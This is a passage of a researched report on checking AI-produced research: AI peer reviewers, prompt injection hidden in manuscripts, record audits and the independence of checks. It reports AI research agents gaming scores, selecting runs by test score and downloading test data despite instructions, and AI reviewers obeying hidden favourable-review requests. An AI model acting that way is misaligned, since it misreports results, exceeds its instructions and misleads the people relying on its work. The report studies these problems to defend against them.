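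The published abstracts give different figures for the main result. The preprint's abstract has acceptance rates of up to 82.0%, but the one that Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published with the conference version has "up to 18%". A copy of the *BadScientist* abstract on the website of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, is missing the number. The most likely explanation is that 18% is the share of papers the models rejected, since 100 − 82 = 18. The 18% figure doesn't match any of the acceptance rates in the table above, the lowest of which is 32.0%, and Liu and colleagues still gave 82% when they cited the conference version in November 2026.

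The models' reviews often identified problems with a paper but accepted it anyway. The researchers used GPT-5 to find reviews that raised concerns about integrity. Depending on how the papers misled, o3's reviews raised such concerns for 26% to 51% of them, but o3 still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. The other two models' reviews rarely raised concerns. Nothing in the review process made the score depend on the written comments.

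Telling the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share flagged with a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When used as a detector, o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also 44.9% of the real ones. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

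These models had no access to code or data, and newer ones might do better. The figures also need checking. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), which the coding agent Claude Code wrote about a version submitted to a Stanford conference, states that the submission contained no experimental results. The audit also wrongly states that OpenAI's public service did not offer o3 or GPT-4.1, which is itself a false alarm by an AI reviewer.

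### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. This can work because a language model receives the manuscript and the editor's request as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction from either. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, by Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, mentions at least 17 preprints with such instructions.

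They also measured the effect on 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half of them accepted. Three models reviewed each paper with and without a hidden request for a favourable review. GPT-4o mini was the most susceptible, and gave twice as many ICLR papers a score of 7 when the request was present. Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to give higher scores, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores hardly changed. The request backfired on one paper, which GPT-4o mini gave a score of 1 after detecting the hidden text. All three are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so these results may not apply to current models.

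ICML, another large machine-learning conference, declared in 2025 that hiding instructions to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. In 2026 its organisers hid their own instructions in the manuscripts to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. These instructions made a careless AI-written review include telltale phrases. The organisers rejected almost 500 papers whose authors had broken that agreement when reviewing.

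### How common AI reviews are, and how good

The publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 researchers in 111 countries in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports that more than half used AI when reviewing, and that 59% of those used it to write the report. That is about three in ten of all respondents. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that language models had entirely written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or about 16,000. Its detector may have misclassified some reviews.

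Two AI-written reviews may amount to only one opinion. TecnoAndroid reports that Giovanni Tripepi, an Italian epidemiologist, received two identical reviews of a manuscript. He concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system, and the editor agreed to ignore both reviews and find new reviewers.

Some conferences now use AI reviews openly. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). King and Worthington, both Harvard researchers, also claim that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct.

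Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* describes a test that paired 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, finds the study interesting but thinks it doesn't substantiate its headline claims. Other comparisons have given mixed results. King and Worthington cite one study in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another in which two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

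These studies measure how useful a review seems to an editor, which matters to an author who wants to improve a paper. But someone deciding whether a result is real needs to know how often the reviewer accepts a false one. The experiments with fabricated papers and planted flaws tested that more directly, though mostly with older models.

Bonifazi and colleagues also compared the scores given to accepted and rejected papers. Human scores were clearly higher for accepted papers in all eight combinations of conference and year, but the models' scores showed no significant difference in 15 of 24 comparisons. The comparison overstates the human reviewers' advantage, because the conferences had used those human scores to decide which papers to accept.

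### Specialists who know the problem

The best reviewers have worked on the same question themselves. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set the First Proof challenge, ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. OpenAI published attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably correct but was no longer confident in another. People at OpenAI had supervised the work to a limited extent and used ChatGPT to help verify it, so the wrong proof had passed some checking before specialists rejected it.

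Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a similar test on experimental work. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result. Two papers are too few to estimate a rejection rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. But these reviewers had already done the work, so they were unusually well placed to see what was missing.

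Even specialists struggle with a badly written proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been competing with OpenAI to solve the problem, called it "a terribly written paper". The mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the proof mainly because the Lean version had compiled. Since they had not each followed the argument, their confidence adds no independent check to Lean's, and it depends on the Lean statement correctly expressing the problem.

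### The limit on reviewers' time

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. If a specialist needed only one week for each manuscript, reading them all would take almost 14 years. No single person would have the expertise to check them all, and only a handful of people may be able to check a particular result. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, they can start with the formal statement and let Lean's kernel check most of the argument.

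Conferences face the same shortage. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. At least two thirds of the committee must have been new. Verma adds that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing in academia. ICLR needed 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions in 2026, about four each.

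A person deciding whether to rely on one result can spend all their reviewers' time on it, while a conference has to review many papers.

### How to run a review

The reviewers should be people who could have done the work. For a new catalyst, that means a chemist who has made similar ones and knows how the measurement can go wrong, even if a more famous chemist is available. It is worth asking each reviewer which parts of the paper they are not competent to judge, and finding someone else for those.

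Before sending out the manuscript, the organiser should list the claims that matter and ask for a separate verdict on each one. A reviewer might mark a claim as checked and correct, plausible but unchecked, or wrong, and should explain how they checked it. An overall score hides this information. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 8 without examining its data, and a third, who does examine the data, gives it 5 because they look invented. The average is 7, which would have passed the stricter threshold in the *BadScientist* experiment. Liu and colleagues go further and propose that authors declare their main claims and feasible tests of them, and that other researchers earn rewards for confirming or refuting each one.

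A concern about integrity should block acceptance until somebody resolves it. Jiang and colleagues recommend that only a senior reviewer be able to override such a concern. The paper must be held for investigation rather than rejected, because false alarms are common. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated and o3 performed as it did in their experiment, it would flag about 41 of the fabricated papers and 427 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged papers would be fabricated. The next step is to ask the authors for the code, data and logs, which usually settle the matter better than rereading the manuscript.

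If a language model will read the manuscript, the organiser should first screen the file for hidden text. One way is to compare the text a program extracts from the file with the text visible on the printed page, and have a person check any differences. The model should then receive only the visible text. Human reviewers should write their verdicts before they see the model's, so that they don't simply adopt it.

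The organiser can also test an AI reviewer by giving it the real manuscript and a copy with a key result changed so that the conclusion no longer follows. If both versions get the same verdict, the review provides little evidence that the conclusion follows from the results. A similar test works with people, provided they agree beforehand to review some manuscripts with planted errors and nobody mistakes the altered copy for the real one.

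## Auditing the code, data and logs behind a result

A process record is the code, data, logs and intermediate outputs behind a reported result. A checker can use it to trace each number in a paper to the run that produced it and to find runs that the paper leaves out. Suppose a paper reports that a new model reached 91% accuracy. The record may show that this was the best of 40 runs, that the other 39 averaged 84%, and that somebody changed the scoring script the day before, none of which a checker would learn by rerunning the final code.

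### How much the record helps

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) had a language model judge whether research projects by two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, contained a particular fault. Half of the projects did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it read only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the logs, intermediate outputs and code.

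The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing measures of success, and trying several methods but reporting only the one with the best test score. An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), describes the cases in more detail. Both systems worked on an invented puzzle, so that they could not have seen the answers in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

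In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that knew the rule would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that the system had made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied, which its papers did not always mention. A reader with only the paper could not have known that the score was impossible.

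Logs can also show how a system chose which results to report. The AI Scientist v2 generates several candidate experiments and picks the most promising. To see whether test scores affected this choice, Luo and colleagues reversed the scores within sets of five candidates, so that the candidate with the weakest training and validation results had the best test score. The system had never chosen that candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. A candidate chosen for its test score may just have been lucky on the test data, and the manuscript reports only the chosen candidate.

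For the auditing test, the earlier version used 200 cases for each fault, and the researchers planted the faults that were rare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, told which fault to look for, was right 51.4% of the time from the manuscript alone and 74.0% with the full record. With the record, it caught 78.3% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 projects contained a fault, it would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound projects. An auditor that didn't know which fault to look for would probably do worse.

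### Tracing a number to its run

Searching a project's files for a reported number is an unreliable way to confirm it when the files contain many results. Suppose a project has 1,000 recorded accuracies, spread at random over the 500 values from 50.0% to 99.9%. The chance that any particular value appears at least once is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so an invented accuracy in that range would usually pass the check.

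An audit is even more likely to miss a real number reported in the wrong place. A paper might give 84.2% as its method's accuracy on the test data when the files show 84.2% for a different model, or for the same model on the data used to tune it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this misattribution, and it was the main fault they found when they traced numbers by hand. A check that searched the files for the reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

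They therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number, such as the name of the method or metric, point to the right result in the files. To account for accidental matches, it compares each match with those for decoys, which are other numbers close to the reported one. The program confirmed 85 numbers, and people who labelled the same numbers without seeing its output agreed on 78 of them.

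However, it confirmed only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and people could trace most of the unconfirmed numbers they checked. An unconfirmed number therefore needs a closer look, but is not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same files confirmed more of the traceable numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

### Audits by language models

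A long project can leave tens of thousands of lines of code, more than most people will read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves a checkpoint after every step. Language models called audit agents search the checkpoints to answer questions about the work.

To test the auditors, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on a project that classified variable stars. They changed 25 of the claims to exaggerate the results, and repeated this with five different selections of 25. They measured success by the F1 score,

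F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m),

where c is the number of corrupted claims the auditor caught, f the number of sound claims it flagged, and m the number of corrupted claims it missed. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 and raises one false alarm scores 48/50, or 0.96. With the checkpoints, an auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.965. With only the report it averaged 0.268, which is roughly the score for catching four of the 25 with no false alarms.

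The same model did less well on the records of two other AI systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. One altered report gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a separate file that the data summary pointed to. In another report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

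The developers of the best-scoring record also designed this test, so somebody else should repeat it. The test also measures only whether a report matches its record. Every planted error contradicted something in the files, so an analysis mistake that the system reported faithfully would not have counted.

In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

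| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Errors reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a fourteenfold improvement. The ratio is fragile because the first group made only one match in total, and a second would have cut it to sevenfold. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the audit agent, since the second group also had a fuller record. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that an hour with the code alone is a poor way to audit a project of this size.

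The auditors also found that the research system had downloaded test data for the protein task, despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers returned to the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued. Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

### Looking for gaming

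In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve published machine-learning models in fields from astronomy to genomics. In a pilot study, the agent received each paper with its code and data as originally released. Severe gaming, such as reporting a score from a favourable part of the test set or copying predictions from earlier runs, occurred in five of the 12 tasks.

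For the main study, the researchers kept the test data out of the agents' reach. One agent improved the model, a separate agent scored it, and a third read the record for signs of gaming. The auditor, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, flagged none of the runs. Because Claude Opus 4.6 was also among the agents under test, the researchers had three different agents audit half of each agent's runs again, and all the verdicts agreed.

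A clean verdict is useful only if the auditor would have caught gaming, so Zhong and colleagues also tested the auditors on the pilot records. Auditors from three model families flagged every known case, and people who checked a sample of clean runs agreed with the auditors' verdicts. But the known cases were severe and came from only five tasks. If each task had one case, an auditor that normally catches 70% of such cases would still catch all five about 17% of the time. The result is even weaker evidence that the auditors would catch gaming too subtle for the researchers to have noticed in the pilot.

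### When the auditor is wrong

Automated auditors can raise false alarms. In its audit of the *BadScientist* code, on the Agents4Science website, Claude Code wrongly claimed that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did not exist. The audit is dated 14 October 2025, and OpenAI had released all four models between April and August of that year. Claude Code was probably relying on old training data, since the audit describes OpenAI's service "as of January 2025". It concluded that nobody could reproduce the work without private access, and recommended asking the researchers whether the model names were typos.

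The same audit also found that the submission had no code for calculating the published acceptance rates from the individual reviews. This finding is useful because nobody can trace the paper's headline numbers without that code. The false warning about the names appears in the same list of "key red flags" and has a higher rating. A person could have checked the names with a quick search.

*ReproBridge* (2026) gives error rates for two AI auditors that checked attempts to reproduce results from research papers. A reproduced number can match the published one even if the agent never ran the right experiment. Two people examined 818 outcomes from eight papers, traced each measurement to the files from the run, and agreed on a label. Against these labels, 88.6% of the flags raised by OpenAI's Codex were correct (precision), and it caught 79.5% of the real problems (recall). Claude's precision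 was 85.7% and its recall 61.5%.

Using more auditors helps only if they miss different things. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had models from two families read 81 pieces of scientific code that failed their tests. All sixteen readings missed the faults in 7 pieces in one arm and 19 in the other. If each reading had an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, all sixteen would miss it about once in 65,000 cases. The auditors evidently shared blind spots, or some of the faults were impossible to see by reading.

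Both explanations probably apply. Two raters judged that, for most of the missed pieces, the written instructions did not settle what the code should do. Other researchers had found faulty tests in the same collection, so some of the code may even have been correct.

### Records that the producer cannot edit

Luo and colleagues planted data leaks for their auditing test by changing the code so that test data entered the training set, then altering the logs to match. An auditor should assume that a dishonest researcher could alter logs just as easily to hide a leak. An AI system that writes its own log could leave out a failed run, even without anything like intent.

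Rerunning an experiment does not always expose a change to its record. *XScientist* (2026) describes a system that stores versions of research work, much as programmers do with code. In one test, the researchers added a harmless print statement to the code of a finished experiment. The recalculated accuracy stayed the same, but a check of the file's contents revealed the change.

Such checks often use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file that gives the same one. A log can link its entries by hashing each one together with the previous hash:

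h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n),

where e_n is the nth entry, h_n its hash and H the hash function. If somebody changes or deletes entry 12, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the hashes. If a colleague in another department receives the latest hash every evening, that colleague can tell if the producer later rewrites an earlier day.

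### What the record cannot show

Hashing a log entry helps detect later changes to it, but doesn't show whether the entry was true when it was made. A run on a private laptop may never be logged. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not catch misuse that leaves no trace in the logs.

An auditor built on the same model as the producer may also repeat the producer's mistakes. A model that misunderstands a statistical test when writing an analysis may well misunderstand it again when auditing that analysis. Under Liu and colleagues' proposals for peer review, several agents that share a model or training data would not count as independent confirmation. Using a second model family is better, but two families can still miss the same faults, as they did with the scientific code that escaped all sixteen readings.

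An audit can miss a flaw that both the auditor and the researchers regard as normal practice. For example, an auditor who shared the A-Lab team's trust in its X-ray analysis could have traced every number correctly and still accepted known disordered compounds as new.

### How to run an audit

Runs need to be recorded before anyone asks for the records. Ding and colleagues found that most AI research systems come without the seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. Ideally, a separate computing service logs every job, including failed and cancelled ones, in storage that the producer cannot edit. Each entry should give the start time, the code version and the data files that the job opened. Auditors can also check the log against bills. If a project paid for 900 hours of processor time but its logged runs account for only 300, the auditor should ask how the other 600 were used.

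The audit should begin with the headline number, because the other checks matter most for the run that produced it. The auditor traces the number from the sentence in the paper back to the table, the output file, the run, and the code and data behind it. At each step, the auditor checks that the method, metric and data set are the ones the paper names. A matching value is not enough, because the paper may attribute it to the wrong method, metric or data set.

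Next, the auditor should check the data splits by finding out when the producer first opened the test data and looking for examples that occur in both the training and test sets, including near-copies and separate scans of the same patient. Leaks can also come from outside, as in the protein project, so the auditor needs a list of everything the code downloaded.

After that, the auditor compares the scoring code for the headline run with the original version and asks for an explanation of every difference. The auditor should also check how many test examples the code scored. If the test set has 10,000 examples and the output file has 500 predictions, the paper should include an explanation.

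Discarded runs take longer to audit because the auditor has to decide which of them were real candidates for the reported result. A run that crashed after a minute hardly counts, but a complete run with a different seed does. The auditor should then find out how the team chose the run it reported. If the team chose it by test score, that score is probably too high, and the paper should at least give the number of candidates and their typical score.

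Before anyone relies on an auditor, whether a person or a program, someone other than the auditor should plant errors in a copy of the record and count how many the auditor finds. Suppose the auditor finds 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds eight real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the record contained about 8/0.8 = 10 real errors, so about two remain. Real errors are often harder to find, so two is probably too low. The planted errors should be of several kinds, because an auditor may find some kinds more reliably than others. When given the full record, the auditor in Luo and colleagues' earlier version was right in 80% of the cases on leaked data but only 70% on selective reporting.

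Every warning from an automated auditor should give the file and line that support it, and a person should check them before acting on the warning. In the experiment with the protein paper, an audit agent reported a numerical inconsistency. A participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent recognised that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim. People should settle such disputes by checking the files, because a language model may also withdraw a correct warning when somebody objects.

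## Choosing and combining checks

Physical experiments, proof checking, replication, expert review and audits each catch some kinds of gaming and miss others. Someone judging a result can first work out which kinds were possible, then choose checks that catch them.

### Which checks catch which kinds of gaming

The table assumes that someone competent runs each check, and that the check was not used to select the result. Proof checking here means running an exported proof through several up-to-date kernels. Replication means a new experiment or new data, scored by newly written code. For a simulated result, it means a run in a separately written simulator.

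| Kind of gaming | Physical experiment | Proof checking | Replication | Expert review | Audit of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical exploit | Catches: real devices have no time step | Misses: kernels check proofs, not simulations | Sometimes: another solver may lack the flaw | Sometimes: the behaviour may look odd | Sometimes: logs may show energy from nowhere |
| Missing physics | Catches: if the effect occurs during the test | Misses: a proof would use the same equations | Sometimes: another simulator may include it | Sometimes: a specialist may know the effect | Misses: the record is accurate |
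| Gamed measurement | Sometimes: needs a second kind of instrument | Misses: kernels take no readings | Sometimes: the new scorer may share the flaw | Sometimes: a specialist may reread the data | Sometimes: raw data may contradict the score |
| Checker bug | Misses: nothing to measure | Sometimes: several kernels may be wrong | Sometimes: a fresh proof attempt may fail | Sometimes: the trick may be visible | Sometimes: the source may show a bypass |
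| Misformalization | Misses: nothing to measure | Misses: the proof is valid | Sometimes: someone may restate the claim correctly | Sometimes: needs a reader for every definition | Sometimes: the code may contain a placeholder |
| Leaked data | Sometimes: new measurements can be fresh data | Misses: kernels see no data | Catches: nobody had the new data | Misses: manuscripts rarely show it | Sometimes: files may show a download or overlap |
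| Invented numbers | Catches: the effect fails to appear | Misses: kernels see no data | Catches: the new results differ | Sometimes: some values are impossible | Sometimes: the log may be false too |
| Persuasive presentation | Catches: wording cannot change a measurement | Sometimes: the headline may exceed the theorem | Catches: wording cannot change a score | Sometimes: it persuades many reviewers | Sometimes: files may contradict the text |

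Even a check rated "catches" can miss a problem if the test is not sensitive enough, and an experiment will not expose an invented figure that happens to be close to the truth. No check is rated "catches" for gamed measurements, checker bugs or misformalization, so they need several partial checks.

The table also shows why general strength is a poor basis for choosing checks. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard each is for a system to pass without being correct. Proof assistants come first, software tests second, physical experiments and simulators third, human experts sixth and a model's own judgement last. The ranking helps when choosing between two checks of the same claim. But proof assistants miss six of the eight kinds of gaming in the table, and only a person reading the definitions is likely to notice a misformalization.

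One result often contains several claims that need different checks. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs telescopes. Follow-up observations test the system's decisions about where to look, but nothing tests its interpretation of a star's spectrum. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes agents that found the right answer in a physics simulation but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. A replication would have confirmed the answer without testing the explanation.

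An audit also combines several jobs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* separates checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the input data. An auditor who does only the second could trace every number correctly and still miss a leak.

Some checks work much better together, as Luo and colleagues found when they gave an auditor the logs and code as well as the manuscript. Chen, Wang and Qu report a similar effect in a test of coding agents that wrote research papers. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also covered the code and results showed that these scores were too high.

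### What a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true once it has passed a check:

P(true | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Here p is the probability, before the check, that the claim is true, t is the chance that a true claim passes, and f is the chance that a false one passes. The numerator is the share of claims that are true and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass.

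All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of the claims a laboratory investigates are true. If a claim is true, the search yields a passing result 90% of the time. If it is false, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing. After a single attempt, a pass makes the claim

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%

likely to be true.

Now suppose the search makes up to 1,000 attempts and stops at the first pass. The chance that a false claim fails every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it eventually passes 63% of the time. Replacing 0.001 with 0.63 lowers the probability that a passing claim is true to 1.4%. The pass is now very little evidence for the claim, even though the scorer is the same and the winning result may look the same.

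The laboratory then gives the winner one test that played no part in the search. This test passes 90% of true results and 1% of false ones. A pass raises the probability that the winner is a true result from 1.4% to 56%.

That calculation assumes that false claims the scorer wrongly accepted are no more likely than other false claims to pass the new test. Suppose instead that half of them are certain to pass, because the scorer and the test have the same weakness. Each of the rest still has a 1% chance of passing, so f is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and a pass raises the probability only to 2.5%. These figures are easier to follow as counts, starting with 100,000 claims.

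| Claims remaining | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Passed in one attempt | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| Passed in up to 1,000 attempts | 900 | about 62,600 | 1.4% |
| Then passed a separate test | 810 | about 630 | 56% |
| Then passed a test that shares half the scorer's failures | 810 | about 31,600 | 2.5% |

Shared failure occurs when a false result passes two checks because both have the same weakness or because a search selected for results that pass both. If only 5% of the false claims that passed the scorer also pass the test, the final probability that a claim is true is 18% instead of 56%.

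A stricter test does not make up for shared failures. If the test passed 0.1% of false results instead of 1%, a pass would raise the probability that a result is true to 93% if the checks failed independently. If half the failures were shared, the probability would still be about 2.5%.

### Do separate checks fail separately?

The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

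Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that takes radar readings and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs from each run with those of a trusted program.

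The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

If version i fails on a fraction p_i of inputs and the versions fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one version fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 similar products, each with one version failing and the rest succeeding. The expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is therefore 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates as 127. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight of the 27 versions failed together.

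One pair of programs shows how strong the effect could be. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 failures in common (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as zero.

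Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each program fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails elsewhere. Each then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. But on the hard inputs they fail together 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 inputs overall. That is a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

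### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the program was too small. They said their own experiments had given different results.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than the ones whose failure rates the critics had published. The critics' experiments had also never tested for statistical independence. A later NASA-led study, in which one of the critics took part, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it. As for experience, an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming had failures that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

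Bishop raises a better objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Many conditions in the missile program are true if any one of many groups of radar points meets them. A mistake about one group shows only when all the other groups fail the condition, and that happens on the same inputs for every program. Unrelated mistakes therefore tend to show up together, which could make this task something of a worst case. However, the NASA program had little scope for this effect, and its versions still failed on the same inputs. On average, having three of its versions vote reduced the failure rate only by a factor of four compared with one version alone.

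The tenfold excess is therefore specific to the missile program, but the case against assuming independence is strong. Knight and Leveson claimed only that, and did not conclude that voting was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding agents, running various models, wrote the 48 qualifying programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of these programs had calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

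Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173.

A check is often a program or a person working from a written description, so the same problems can arise. Two checks can also pass the same false result through different flaws, as two kernels did with the Collatz disproof. Nobody can measure the overlap between very reliable checks. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two checks each pass one false result in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will pass one in 100 million, and no laboratory has a collection of false results large enough to test that. Anyone combining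 checks therefore has to keep the overlap small by choosing them carefully.

### Choosing the checks and their order

At least one check should be kept out of the search. In the invented example, the separate test raised the probability to 56% because the laboratory used it only once. If the search could try 100 candidates on that test, a false claim would pass it about 63% of the time, and a pass would leave the probability at about 2%. Someone other than the producer should run the reserved check and send the verdict to whoever makes the decision. This applies to instruments and kernels as well as held-back data.

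It is better to combine checks that fail for different reasons. It helps to list everything two checks both depend on, such as data, equations, definitions, instruments or an AI model's training. A shared written description is easy to overlook. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. Every fault that remained when they compared the programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Later tests found another fault common to the supposedly perfect programs, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

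For this reason, Bishop suggests that engineers may do better to vary the whole approach than to write another version of the same program. Nuclear plants, for instance, use both shutdown rods and borated water. Two checks that err in opposite directions are better still. Bishop describes a pair of programs in which one could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so they were never both wrong at once.

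When checks disagree, the result should be investigated rather than decided by majority vote or rejected automatically. Suppose that independent checks each pass 10% of false results and 90% of true ones. A majority vote of three checks would pass 2.8% of false results, while requiring two checks to both pass would let through only 1%, with less work. But the stricter rule would also pass only 81% of true results, against 97% for the majority vote.

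Cheap checks should usually come first. Suppose an energy calculation costs $100 and has a 30% chance of ruling a result out, while a wind-tunnel test costs $50,000 and has a 60% chance. Starting with the calculation costs an average of $35,100 (100 + 0.7 × 50,000), compared with $50,040 (50,000 + 0.4 × 100) for starting with the wind-tunnel test. In general, if the checks reject results independently, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of rejection. A cheap check should not go first if it could spoil a later one, for example by opening an untrusted Lean file on the computer that holds the trusted statement.

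A team should retire a check once its verdicts have guided the search. If a test passes 1% of false results and the team revises its result after every failure, the chance of a false pass within 20 rounds is about 18% even if the revisions are random, and higher if the team learns what the test looks for. Repeated feedback from a reviewer can weaken that reviewer as a check in the same way. A retired check can still rule results out, because only its passes become less reliable.

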